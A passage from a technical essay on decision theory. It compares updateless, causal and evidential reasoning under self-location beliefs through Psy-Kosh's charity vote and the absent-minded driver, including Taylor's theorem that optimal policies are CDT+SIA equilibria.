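Some of the disagreement remains even if both agents search for proofs. In the coin problem, "10 on either side" and "20 on either side" are both equilibria, and a proof-searching UDT1.1 agent selects the better one. Slepnev's matching game shows that UDT1 is sometimes enough to do this, but it doesn't show that UDT1.1 never does. Demski argued that an optimal policy is always an equilibrium in the framework of *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, so choosing the best whole policy can be thought of as choosing among equilibria. He was right, at least for agents that run the same program. For players with different programs, he looked to cooperative oracles, a construction meant to lead them to good equilibria.

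The following year, in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski proposed that UDT1 was equivalent to CDT with the self-indication assumption, and that UDT1.1 added coordination of the whole policy. He withdrew this after Dai pointed out that UDT1 coordinates better than EDT with the self-sampling assumption (a rival rule for reasoning about one's place in the world), which in turn coordinates better than CDT with the self-indication assumption. The versions of CDT and EDT compared here take the agent's choices at other observations as fixed. UDT1 does not require this, so a UDT1 agent that believes its two answers in the coin problem must agree can change both from "10" to "20" at once.

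## The charity vote: why the best answer is not the only equilibrium

In Psy-Kosh's charity vote, unlike in the coin problem and Dai's problem of the two copies, an agent's ranking of the available policies can change after its observation. Ten people with the same aim can agree beforehand on the best way to vote, but each person who then has to vote receives evidence that seems to favour voting the other way.

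### The problem and its two answers

The ten people all want the same charity to receive as much money as possible. An organiser puts them in separate rooms and flips a coin. If it lands heads, he picks one of them at random to be a decider. If it lands tails, he picks nine. He tells each person privately whether they are a decider, and asks every decider to say "yea" or "nay". His donation depends on the coin and the answers:

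| | Heads: one decider | Tails: nine deciders |
|---|---|---|
| **All deciders say "yea"** | $100 | $1,000 |
| **All deciders say "nay"** | $700 | $700 |
| **Deciders disagree** | cannot happen | nothing |

These rules come from *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, a LessWrong post that simplified the puzzle. In Psy-Kosh's original, twenty people drew marbles from a bucket that held either 18 green and 2 red or the reverse, and those with green marbles had to answer. Psy-Kosh was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky's puzzle about copies of one person in green and red rooms, and wanted to show that the difficulty remains when nobody is copied. That is why the problem is called non-anthropic. Anthropic reasoning starts from the fact that one exists, or from one's place among many observers. One reader still called the problem anthropic, arguing that deciders who are certain to answer alike might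 as well be copies.

Before the coin lands, a plan for all deciders to say "yea" has an expected donation of $0.5\times100+0.5\times1000=550$ dollars. A plan for all to say "nay" yields 700 for certain. If people have different plans, the best arrangement is for one person to say "yea" and nine to say "nay". This yields only 355, because on tails the deciders agree only if the organiser leaves out the person who plans to say "yea". Randomising cannot beat the best fixed arrangement, since the expected donation is linear in each person's own probability of saying "yea". The optimal policy is therefore for everyone to say "nay", and UDT recommends it.

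Now suppose that one of the ten learns that she is a decider. She had one chance in ten of hearing this on heads and nine in ten on tails, so by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{tails}\mid\text{decider})=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9.$$

If she now values a unanimous "yea" at $0.9\times1000+0.1\times100=910$ and a unanimous "nay" at 700, "yea" looks better. The post challenged readers to find the mistake in this second calculation and gave no credit for replying that UDT requires the first answer.

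### Two equilibria

One reader wrote the decider's expected donation as a function of how the other deciders vote. Let $P$ be the probability that the other eight deciders all say "yea" if the coin landed tails and she says "yea". Let $Q$ be the corresponding probability for "nay". The expected donation is $10+900P$ if she says "yea" and $70+630Q$ if she says "nay", after correcting a slip in one of the reader's coefficients.

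To test whether a policy is a Nash equilibrium, we hold the other votes fixed and ask whether she would gain by changing hers:

| | The others say "yea" | The others say "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| **She says "yea"** | 910 | 10 |
| **She says "nay"** | 70 | 700 |

If the others say "nay", switching to "yea" would give her 10 instead of 700. If the others say "yea", switching to "nay" would give her 70 instead of 910. Both policies are equilibria, so requiring an equilibrium does not by itself favour "nay".

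She would reach the same verdict on both policies without updating. Her vote matters only if she is a decider, which has a prior probability of one half. Before the coin toss, switching alone from "nay" to "yea" therefore has an expected cost of 345, half the 690 in the table, and switching alone from "yea" to "nay" has an expected cost of 420, half of 840. Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz noticed the same equivalence in a related puzzle, described below. Updating changes which equilibrium looks best, but not which policies are equilibria. For a decider, it raises the expected value of the "yea" equilibrium from 550 to 910, while the "nay" equilibrium stays at 700.

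A theorem by Stuart Armstrong helps to explain why "yea" passes the test although it is worse ex ante. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, considered identical agents who share all their preferences and cannot communicate, any one of whom can carry out some plan alone. He proved that if their common strategy is a local maximum, meaning that they cannot improve it by all making the same small change, then it is a Nash equilibrium. His proof relies on two facts: expected utility is linear in each agent's own probabilities, and identical agents contribute equally to the effect of a small common change. Both hold in the charity vote. If every decider says "yea" with probability $p$, the ex ante expected donation is

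$$U(p)=350-300p+500p^9+350(1-p)^9.$$

If all ten people lower $p$ from 1 by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the expected donation falls by about $4200\varepsilon$. Each person's share of this is $420\varepsilon$, so by linearity one person who switches completely while the others don't lowers the expected donation by 420, as calculated above. As $p$ falls further, $U$ drops from 550 to a minimum of about 160 near $p=0.71$. It does not exceed 550 again until $p$ is about 0.05, so the group benefits from leaving "yea" only if everyone switches together and almost completely.

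The minimum is also an equilibrium. When the others say "yea" with probability 0.71, either answer gives a decider the same expected donation, so she cannot gain by changing hers.

### Why the updated comparison misleads

The comparison of 910 with 700 does not hold the other votes fixed. "Yea" is worth 910 only if the other eight also say "yea", and "nay" is worth 700 only if they also say "nay". If their votes do not depend on the decider's, she can only compare the two numbers in one column of the table, so she has no argument for "yea" unless she already has reason to think that the others will say it.

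But perhaps their votes are correlated. The ten people have the same information and the same aim, and if they also reason alike, a decider may be right to set both $P$ and $Q$ to one. In that case 910 is the correct expected donation, given that she is a decider and that all deciders say "yea". But she has left out the possibility of not being a decider. She would then have thought heads 90% likely, and would have valued the "yea" policy at $0.9\times100+0.1\times1000=190$. She was equally likely to be a decider or not, so the policy's expected value before she learned her role is the average of 910 and 190, which is the original 550. The "nay" policy is worth 700 whether or not she is a decider.

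Another reader made the point by counting who guesses the coin correctly. Whichever way it lands, nine of the ten people guess correctly from what the organiser tells them, and one guesses wrong. Each decider is right to be 90% confident of tails, but half the time the coin lands heads, and the only decider is the person who guessed wrong.

The updated calculation also counts the donation on tails too many times, because nine deciders each include the whole of a single donation in their expected value. Several answers to the post proposed dividing the donation among the deciders. If each decider received an equal share to pass on to the charity, the expected share would be $0.9\times1000/9+0.1\times100=110$ for "yea" and $0.9\times700/9+0.1\times700=140$ for "nay", the same ratio as 550 to 700. If the organiser instead made a separate full donation for each decider, the group would expect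 $0.5\times9\times1000+0.5\times100=4550$ from "yea" and 3500 from "nay", so "yea" would be the best policy and the updated comparison would be right.

The problem therefore gives no reason to doubt that tails is 90% likely. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010), in *The Puzzle of the Hats*, found a similar gap between what a person should believe and how she should bet for a group. Three players each receive a white or a black hat at random and see only the other two players' hats. A player who sees two hats of the same colour should assign probability one half to the claim that the hats do not all match. A bookmaker offers to buy a single bet on that claim for $2, with the seller paying $4 if the claim is true. The price is fair given that probability, but she should not offer to sell. If the hats do not all match, she is the only player who sees two hats of the same colour, so her offer costs the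 group $2. If they all match, the other two players are in the same position, and if they offer to sell, the group wins $2 whether or not she offers.

In the hats puzzle, as in the charity vote, the number of people who receive the evidence depends on the fact it is evidence about. But the hats puzzle has only one symmetric equilibrium, in which nobody offers to sell, so players who look for a symmetric equilibrium find the right answer. In the charity vote, they may find "yea" instead, because it is also a symmetric equilibrium.

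Another response is to keep both the updating and the correlation between votes, and accept "yea". An evidential decision theorist who updates, and who is sure that all deciders will answer alike, compares an expected $910 for "yea" with $700 for "nay". *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends such agents, and argues that certain updating rules have their own justification as rules about evidence, so working badly with EDT does not by itself make them wrong. This is a fair defence of the 90% belief but a weaker defence of the vote, because a group of these agents raises $150 less on average than a group that says "nay", and before the coin toss every member would want to bind the group to "nay".

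### Voting "nay" without knowing how the others will vote

The charity vote was the counterexample to Slepnev's claim that a player can use UDT unilaterally. As the table shows, if the others have all decided to say "yea", a lone "nay" reduces the decider's expected donation from 910 to 70. Slepnev conceded that a player has to assume something about the others, but he did not withdraw his idea altogether and said that it kept "flip-flopping" for him.

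How much a player needs to assume about the other votes depends on how she thinks they are related. If she thinks they are independent of one another and of hers, "nay" is better unless she thinks each of the others is more than about 71% likely to say "yea", because a "yea" on tails is worthless unless all eight others say it too. If she gives each of them an even chance of saying "yea", her own "yea" is worth about 14 and "nay" about 72. If she is instead certain that the other eight will agree with one another, but doesn't know on which answer, "yea" is better when she thinks they are more than about 45% likely to choose it. With even chances, "yea" is then worth 460 and "nay" 385. So a player who thinks "yea" and "nay" equally likely from the others should vote "nay" if their votes are independent and "yea" if they are sure to agree.

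Even chances are also hard to defend as a final belief. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz made this point about a vote in which three people choose between "continue" and "divert". If it is rational for one voter to think the others equally likely to vote either way, it is rational for them to think the same of her. She can work out from this how they will vote, so she should no longer give the two votes equal chances. Schwarz concludes that a voter needs beliefs she would still hold after deliberating, which means an equilibrium, and his game has three. In the charity vote, a decider who starts from even, independent chances will come to expect "nay" from everyone. If she starts by expecting the others to vote as a block, the same kind of reasoning leads her to "yea".

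*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* raises the general question of how two UDT agents are supposed to predict and trust each other. In most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium, they learn what to expect through repeated play, real or imagined. Repetition would not guarantee a good result here. If deciders began by saying "yea" more than 71% of the time, and each used the others' past votes to predict their next ones, they would learn to say "yea" every time.

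The charity vote shows that the players need more than rationality and the lack of an incentive to cheat, which Slepnev thought were enough. Ten honest people who all updated, and all expected to vote alike, would settle on "yea", and none of them could do better by voting "nay" alone. The reason to vote "nay" is the expectation that the others will also rank policies by the prior. Strangers would have to infer that the others will do this, while a group that met beforehand could establish it quickly, since 700 is more than 550.

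### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong also developed a theory in which each agent votes "nay" because it reasons as if the others will vote the same way. Armstrong (2017) explained the theory through the Sleeping Beauty problem in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Beauty wakes on Monday. If a fair coin landed tails, she then loses her memory of that day and wakes again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about what probability she should give to tails when she wakes, and Armstrong tried to work out what she should do without settling that question.

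Suppose that at each waking she can buy, for £$x$, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and that all her money goes to one cause. Before the experiment, she expects a policy of buying to yield

$$\tfrac12\cdot2(1-x)+\tfrac12(-x)=1-\tfrac32x,$$

so she wants to buy whenever the price is below £2/3. She bets as if tails had probability two thirds, because on tails she buys twice. The same method applied to the charity vote gives 550 for "yea" and 700 for "nay", and the deciders vote as if tails had probability one half, because the organiser donates once however many deciders there are.

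Beauty's wakings are identical, so she knows she will decide alike on both days. For agents who are not identical, Armstrong defined a *linking* as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach, such as "we will both decide the same way" or "we will decide in opposite ways". A linking is *self-confirming* if, when both agents believe it, they reach decisions that make it true. Two identical agents who believe they will decide alike do decide alike. If they believe they will decide in opposite ways, they reason identically from that belief and again decide alike, so their belief is false.

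An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the probabilities an outside observer would assign to the possible worlds. In the charity vote, an outside observer always knows that there is at least one decider, so they learn nothing about the coin from that fact and assign one half each to heads and tails. If all ten people adopt the linking "all deciders answer alike", each compares 550 with 700 and says "nay", which makes the linking true.

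This result requires both parts of the definition. If the deciders correctly treated their votes as linked but used the updated probability of 90%, they would compare 910 with 700 and all say "yea". If they used the prior but treated the other votes as fixed, "yea" would remain an equilibrium.

Testing for an equilibrium means changing one person's vote while holding the others fixed, whereas Armstrong's agents consider what happens if they all change their votes. Linking their decisions rules out the cases in which a decider votes against the rest, worth 10 and 70 in the table, which are what make "yea" stable. Counting each observation as one player has the same effect. If the ten people were copies of one agent, changing the response to "you are a decider" from "yea" to "nay" would change every decider's vote and raise the ex ante expected donation from 550 to 700. The "yea" policy is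 therefore a CDT equilibrium but not an EDT equilibrium, since an EDT equilibrium, despite its name, is defined by ex ante utilities rather than updated ones. Ten separate people don't share a program as copies would, so their votes change together only if their decisions are linked.

An agent still cannot use the theory unilaterally, because it adopts linkings only with agents that would do the same and so needs to know something about them. Agents may also have several linkings to choose from, so the problem of selecting an equilibrium becomes one of selecting a linking. Armstrong observed that CDT itself can be seen as accepting the linking that the other agent will maximise its utility as if the decisions were independent. Read literally, his definition also allows "all deciders say 'yea'", because anyone who believes it does best to say "yea".

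Armstrong claimed only that agents who follow his theory can secure certain gains, not that the theory is ideal. He considered it incomplete without an agreed way to divide those gains, because agents who are not identical may disagree about who should get more. Ten people who care about the same charity have no gains to divide, so they can rank linkings by the donation each leads to, provided they all judge it as of before the coin toss.

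## The absent-minded driver: one observation met more than once

The absent-minded driver makes the same observation at two different times and cannot tell them apart, so any policy she adopts applies at both. She therefore has to coordinate with herself, whereas in the charity vote each decider heard the organiser's message only once and the votes that had to agree were cast by different people. Her problem distinguishes CDT equilibria, where she cannot gain by changing what she does on one occasion, from EDT equilibria, where she cannot gain by changing what she does on every occasion at once.

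### The problem and the paradox

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver in a bar planning her journey home. To get home, which is worth 4, she must leave the motorway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If she passes both exits, she spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when she reaches one she does not remember whether she has already passed another.

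If she continues with probability $p$ at each exit, she gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and ends up at the motel with probability $p^2$. Her ex ante expected utility is

$$U(p)=4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2.$$

The expected payoff is highest at $p=2/3$, where it equals 4/3. A driver who cannot randomise must either always leave, for a payoff of 0, or always continue, for a payoff of 1.

The paradox is easiest to see without randomisation. In the bar, the driver decides always to continue. When she reaches an exit, she reasons that her plan takes her past both exits, so she is equally likely to be at either. Leaving now would be worth 0 or 4 with equal probability, so 2 on average, while keeping to her plan is worth 1. She wants to change the plan, although she knew all along that she would reach an exit and her preferences are the same as before. If she then infers that she would also have left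 at the first exit, she must be at the first exit now, where it is better to continue, as she first planned.

Randomisation does not remove the conflict. A driver who follows the optimal policy always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time. SIA weights each exit by how often she can expect to be there, so it gives probability 3/5 to the first exit and 2/5 to the second. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that she is at the first exit. Suppose she holds $\alpha$ fixed and chooses a new probability $p$ of continuing, both for this exit and for any that remains. She then expects

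$$\alpha(4p-3p^2)+(1-\alpha)(4-3p).$$

The best choice is $p=(7\alpha-3)/(6\alpha)$, or zero if that is negative. With $\alpha=3/5$, it is $p=1/3$. She values this new plan at 9/5 and the old one at 8/5, yet a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every exit gets only 1 on average. The formula gives the original 2/3 only if $\alpha=1$, meaning she is certain she has not yet passed an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein found that belief unreasonable.

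Her mistake is to hold $\alpha$ fixed. The belief of 3/5 is right for a driver who continues with probability 2/3, but a driver who continues with probability 1/3 should think it 3/4 likely that she is at the first exit. If she recalculates her belief and plans again, she will want to change the plan again. The only consistent policy, meaning one she would not want to change after recalculating, is to continue with probability 4/9. It is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the optimal policy is worth.

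Beliefs can shift in this way even for someone who has nothing to decide. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) described a passenger in a car that leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections. They pointed out that absent-minded people's probabilities may change without new information. At the start, the passenger gives probability 1/2 to the car leaving at the first intersection. When he finds himself at an intersection he cannot identify, SIA gives probability 2/3 to its being the first, and therefore only 1/3 to the car leaving at the first intersection.

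### Controlling one exit at a time

In what Piccione and Rubinstein called the modified multiselves approach, the driver controls only her action at the present exit and assumes that she continues with probability 2/3 at the other. Under the optimal policy, she compares

$$\text{leave: }\tfrac35\cdot0+\tfrac25\cdot4=\tfrac85,\qquad \text{continue: }\tfrac35\cdot2+\tfrac25\cdot1=\tfrac85.$$

The 2 is her expected payoff if she continues past the first exit, since she then gets home with probability 1/3 and reaches the motel with probability 2/3. Leaving and continuing are equally good, so she has no reason to deviate from the policy. The optimal policy is therefore a CDT equilibrium.

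Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) concluded that the driver's considerations in the bar differ from those on the road, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. They argued that a driver at one exit can determine only what she does there, not what she does at the other exit. She also knows that she reasons the same way at both exits. In their view, she can coordinate the two choices only while planning the journey.

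Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied that these assumptions are plausible but not compulsory. Their critics had described control over a later exit as a mysterious psychic process. Piccione and Rubinstein asked what psychic process would convince the driver that changing her action now is an isolated event that gives no evidence of what she will do later in identical circumstances. An evidential decision theorist would raise the same objection.

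They also criticised Joseph Halpern's suggestion that the driver should reconsider her plan only at the first exit. One defence of it is that if she wants to change her plan, she must be at the first exit, since she would have changed it as soon as she could. They replied that she should then also draw conclusions from not wanting to change it.

Piccione and Rubinstein showed that the conflict can return by imagining a driver who uses a computer program to find the rational policy. At each exit, she can type "Y" to carry out the program's answer, or "N" to replace the program with one that continues with some fixed probability from then on. If the program's answer is to continue with probability 2/3 and the replacement continues with probability 1/3, "N" appears to be worth 9/5 and "Y" 8/5, as before.

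This option changes the problem, however, because it lets the driver behave differently at the two exits. If she types "N" with probability $r$ whenever the program asks, her ex ante expected utility is

$$r+(1-r)\cdot\tfrac23\,(2+r)=\tfrac43+\tfrac r3-\tfrac{2r^2}{3}.$$

Always typing "N" is worth 1, as expected, but typing it a quarter of the time is worth 1.375, slightly more than 4/3. So the driver is right to see some value in "N", and a UDT agent would sometimes type it too. This doesn't show that 2/3 is wrong for a driver without a computer.

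Dai wondered why anyone needed a new notion of optimality at the exits when the driver could recall or recompute the plan she made in the bar. His LessWrong post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, gives the UDT1 solution. The driver is a program that takes a random string as input, and the world calls it up to twice with independent strings. The program calculates that the average payoff is highest if it returns "exit" for one third of the possible strings, and does so. It never uses the probability of being at the first exit. One contributor to the discussion thought that UDT therefore gave the right action but an unsatisfying account of what the driver should believe.

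### Taylor's theorem

The plan made in the bar and the choice made at the exit agree under other payoffs too. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that in any finite decision problem of this kind, every optimal policy passes their modified test. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proved the corresponding result for UDT in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*.

A memoryless Cartesian environment consists of states, actions and observations, together with:

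- an initial state $s_0$ and a set of terminal states, at which the process ends
- a transition function $t(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$
- an observation function $m(s)$, which gives what the agent sees in state $s$
- a utility $u(s)$ for each terminal state.

The agent remembers nothing, so its policy $\pi(a\mid o)$ is the probability of action $a$ given only the current observation $o$. The environment may return to an earlier state, but Taylor assumes the expected number of steps is always finite. The framework can also represent many problems with a predictor, if the predictor works by running a copy of the agent.

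Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the agent's expected utility from state $s$ onwards. In a terminal state, it is $u(s)$. In every other state, it depends on the Q function, which gives the expected utility of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}t(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\pi(s'),\qquad V_\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid m(s))\,Q_\pi(s,a).$$

The ex ante expected utility is $U(\pi)=V_\pi(s_0)$. The frequency of a state, $F_\pi(s)$, is the expected number of times the agent is in it. An agent that observes $o$ then gives each state the SIA weight

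$$\mathrm{SIA}_\pi(s\mid o)=\begin{cases}F_\pi(s)&\text{if }m(s)=o\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Taylor does not rescale these weights to add up to one. Rescaling would not change which action is best, and it would be impossible when the observation never occurs under the policy.

A policy is locally optimal if, for every observation $o$ and every action $a$ with $\pi(a\mid o)>0$,

$$a\in\arg\max_{a'}\sum_s \mathrm{SIA}_\pi(s\mid o)\,Q_\pi(s,a').$$

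In words, the agent uses only actions that look best to a causal decision theorist with SIA beliefs, which is the condition for a CDT equilibrium. The theorem is that every policy with the highest $U(\pi)$ is locally optimal.

To prove it, suppose that a policy is not locally optimal. Then at some observation $o$ it gives positive probability to an action $b$, although another action $a$ has a higher weighted sum. Change the policy slightly, so that at $o$ the agent takes $a$ with probability $\varepsilon$ more than before and $b$ with probability $\varepsilon$ less. Every time the agent observes $o$ in some state $s$, this change adds $\varepsilon\,[Q_\pi(s,a)-Q_\pi(s,b)]$ to its expected utility, apart from terms in $\varepsilon^2$ and higher powers, which come from making the change on several occasions at once. The agent is in state $s$ an expected $F_\pi(s)$ times, so the total change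 in $U$ is

$$\varepsilon\sum_{s:\,m(s)=o}F_\pi(s)\,\bigl[Q_\pi(s,a)-Q_\pi(s,b)\bigr]$$

plus those smaller terms. The sum is positive because $a$ has the higher weighted sum. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the new policy has a higher ex ante expected utility than the old one, so the old one was not optimal.

The proof also explains why the causal calculation needs SIA weights. Changing a policy affects every occasion on which the observation occurs, and the frequencies count those occasions. For the driver, the quantities are:

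| State | Frequency | $Q$ of leaving | $Q$ of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First exit** | $1$ | $0$ | $4-3p$ |
| **Second exit** | $p$ | $4$ | $1$ |

The weighted sums are $4p$ for leaving and $4-2p$ for continuing. Subtracting the first from the second gives $4-6p$, the slope of $U(p)=4p-3p^2$. The sums are equal only at the optimal policy, $p=2/3$. A driver who never continues would do better by continuing once, and one who always continues would do better by leaving once, so the optimal policy is the only CDT equilibrium in this problem.

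The theorem does not imply that the optimal policy gives the driver the highest expected utility once she is at an exit. One of Dai's readers let her belief vary with her policy, setting $\alpha=1/(1+p)$, and found that her expected utility at an exit is then $(8p-6p^2)/(1+p)$. This is highest near $p=0.53$, where it is about 1.67, compared with 1.6 under the optimal policy. But this calculation counts journeys that reach both exits twice, although the driver receives the payoff only once. When she plans at the bar, continuing with probability 0.53 has an expected utility of about 1.28, less than the optimal policy's 4/3.

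### What happens without randomisation

Taylor's proof relies on small changes in probability, which a driver who cannot randomise cannot make. Her best policy is always to continue, which is worth 1. But at an exit, she values a single deviation to leaving at 2, so this policy is not a CDT equilibrium. Always leaving is not an equilibrium either. A driver with that policy is certain to be at the first exit, and if she continued just once, she would leave at the second exit and get home, which is worth 4. As Dai noted in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, no deterministic choice passes the test that Aumann and his co-authors proposed, although always continuing is clearly better than always leaving.

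The value of 2 would be correct if she could leave at exactly one of the two exits, picked at random, but no policy available to her does that. Always continuing is still an EDT equilibrium among deterministic policies, because a driver who changes her action at both exits gets 0 instead of 1. Slepnev's result therefore holds with or without randomisation if the players in his game are observations, but it requires an agent that can randomise if they are single occasions.

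Aumann and his co-authors thought the case without randomisation uninteresting. Piccione and Rubinstein disagreed, because what is rational depends on the alternatives a person has, and a person may have no randomising device. They also proved, following John Isbell's 1957 work, that only absent-minded agents can gain by randomising at the moment of choice. If an observation occurs at most once in any course of events, expected utility is linear in the probabilities of the actions taken there, so some single action is at least as good as any mixture. If the observation can occur twice, some outcomes may require the agent to act differently on the two occasions, as the driver must to get home. Only a randomising policy can reach such an outcome.

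Randomising may not be enough when another player has opposing aims. Lambert and colleagues added a policeman who waits either at the first exit or on the motorway beyond both exits. The driver gets 1 if she escapes and 0 if he catches her, and a camera ensures that he catches her if she takes the second exit. If she continues at each exit with probability $p$ and he waits at the first exit with probability $q$, her expected utility is $p^2q+(1-p)(1-q)$. This is convex in $p$, so she does best by always continuing or always leaving. But he can catch her by waiting on the motorway if she always continues, or at the first exit if she always leaves. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in which she randomises separately at each exit.

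If each occasion is a player, the game does have an equilibrium, as Lambert and colleagues proved for every finite game. In it, the driver continues with probability about 0.62, and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability about 0.45. The driver escapes about 38% of the time, but she would escape about 55% of the time if she always left and the policeman kept the same strategy. In a problem with only one agent, an optimal policy always exists if the agent can randomise, and it is an equilibrium by Taylor's theorem.

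### What two independent players could get

The driver can't do better than 4/3 only because she must treat both exits alike. Suppose instead that each exit has its own player, who knows which exit it is, and that the first continues with probability $p_1$ and the second with probability $p_2$. Their shared expected utility is $p_1(4-3p_2)$, and they get 4 if the first player always continues and the second always leaves. As in the earlier example with three exits, the driver's policy is not an equilibrium for these players.

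Itzhak Gilboa's game, in which two agents replace the driver, stays closer to her situation. They are equally likely to come to the first exit, do not know who comes first, and take each other's behaviour as given. If they continue with probabilities $a$ and $b$, they expect

$$\tfrac12a(4-3b)+\tfrac12b(4-3a)=2a+2b-3ab.$$

The only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike has $a=b=2/3$ and is worth 4/3, as in the original problem. There are two other equilibria, in which one agent always continues and the other always leaves. If the agent who continues comes first, they get home, and otherwise they end up in the disastrous area, so these equilibria are worth 2 on average. Piccione and Rubinstein pointed out that the driver in the original problem cannot achieve this.

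Gilboa's game has the same structure as Dai's problem of the two copies. If one agent raises its probability from 2/3 by $\varepsilon$ and the other lowers its own by the same amount, their expected utility rises to $4/3+3\varepsilon^2$. Dai's copies could achieve such a gain because each had received a different number. The driver sees the same thing at both exits, so no policy can assign different actions at the two exits. So when Slepnev says that UDT gives the players their highest possible expected utility, he must mean the highest possible for players who act alike whenever they observe the same thing.

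### A worse equilibrium

The converse of Taylor's theorem is false, and Dai showed this by changing the driver's payoffs. In a comment on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he made the first exit worth 1, the second exit 0 and passing both exits 2. The driver's ex ante expected utility is then

$$U(p)=(1-p)+2p^2=1-p+2p^2.$$

Always continuing is the best policy and is worth 2. Always leaving is worth only 1, but it is also a CDT equilibrium. Under that policy she is certain to be at the first exit, and if she continued just once, she would leave at the second exit and get 0. In a third equilibrium, she continues with probability 1/4. Both actions then have a weighted sum of 1, but the policy is worth only 0.875, the lowest value of any policy in this problem.

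A driver who always leaves can't do better by changing her policy slightly. If she continues with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at every exit, she loses about $\varepsilon$, because after passing the first exit she will usually leave at the second. She does better than always leaving only if she continues more than half the time. Always leaving is therefore a local maximum, like the "yea" policy in the charity vote.

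Dai took the example to show that CDT with SIA is implausible as a theory of how to choose. The driver who always leaves knows that she will reason the same way at both exits and that she would get 2 by continuing at both, but she leaves because she treats her action at the other exit as fixed. Always leaving is not an EDT equilibrium, because changing her action at both exits raises her expected utility from 1 to 2. Always continuing is the only EDT equilibrium, since the driver has just one observation.

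Taylor concludes that a UDT agent can be seen as following CDT with SIA, plus some method of ensuring that its policy is the best overall and not merely a local optimum. Dai's example shows that local optimality alone allows a policy worth half as much as the best one, even with one agent and one observation.

### The evidential counterpart

In a comment on Taylor's post, Caspar Oesterheld proved a similar result for evidential decision theory. His result requires a different rule for the agent's beliefs about where it is, a version of the self-sampling assumption. An agent that observes $o$ gives each course of events its probability conditional on $o$ occurring at least once, then divides that probability equally among the occasions in that course of events on which $o$ occurs. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, this rule gives heads a probability of one half when Beauty wakes (the halfer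 position), and SIA gives it one third (the thirder position). Piccione and Rubinstein described both rules in 1997 but did not decide between them.

The evidential driver supposes that if she continues with probability $p$ here, she does so at both exits. She gets home with probability $p(1-p)$, and half of that probability goes to being at the first exit on such a journey and half to being at the second. The probability of ending at the motel, $p^2$, divides in the same way. Her expected utility at an exit is

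$$2\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}2\cdot4+2\cdot\frac{p^2}2\cdot1=4p-3p^2,$$

which is the function she maximised in the bar.

For the general case, let $\tau$ be a course of events, $n_o(\tau)$ the number of times that $o$ occurs in it, and $\pi_{o\to a}$ the policy that agrees with $\pi$ except that it prescribes $a$ at $o$. The agent values $a$ at

$$\sum_{\tau:\,n_o(\tau)>0}n_o(\tau)\cdot\frac{1}{n_o(\tau)}\cdot\frac{P(\tau\mid\pi_{o\to a})}{P(o\mid\pi_{o\to a})}\,U(\tau).$$

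The two factors with $n_o(\tau)$ cancel. The denominator, the probability that $o$ occurs at least once, does not depend on $a$, because the agent cannot respond to $o$ before observing it. Courses of events in which $o$ never occurs do not depend on $a$ either, so leaving them out does not affect which action is best. The agent therefore chooses the action that maximises $U(\pi_{o\to a})$. A policy is an EDT equilibrium if it already chooses such an action at each observation. Every optimal policy is an EDT equilibrium.

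Dai remarked that dividing the probability among occasions and adding it up again achieves nothing. Oesterheld agreed that the step is mathematically pointless, but he had included it because people normally expect an evidential decision theorist to have beliefs about where she is.

In the 1997 debate, Piccione and Rubinstein credited Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern with noticing that, under the halfer's rule, any fixed policy has the same expected utility in the bar and at the exit. Schwarz (2008) argued in *The Absentminded Driver* that the paradox depends on the thirder's answer and disappears for halfers. But Piccione and Rubinstein had thought that the paradox would remain under either rule, and found that their own solution fails under the halfer's.

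The disagreement arises because each belief rule works with a different decision theory. Under the optimal policy, a halfer thinks it 2/3 likely that she is at the first exit. If she controls only the present exit, leaving is worth 4/3 to her and continuing is worth 5/3, so she deviates. A thirder who assumes that she acts alike at both exits goes wrong as well, by counting some journeys twice. For each combination, the table gives the probability of continuing on which the driver settles, and what it is worth from the bar:

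| | Thirder (SIA) | Halfer |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes her action at this exit only (CDT)** | 0.67, worth 1.333 | 0.74, worth 1.316 |
| **Changes her action at both exits (EDT)** | 0.53, worth 1.275 | 0.67, worth 1.333 |

The halfer's rule has an odd consequence in the combination that works. Under the optimal policy, a journey ends at the first exit with probability 1/3. A halfer assigns all of that probability to being at the first exit, and splits the remaining 2/3 equally between the two exits. If she learns that she is at the first exit, she should therefore think it 50% likely that she will leave there, even though her randomising device makes her leave with probability 1/3. SIA avoids this, but has to be paired with CDT, which allows the inferior equilibria.

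### Betting arguments and symmetric observations

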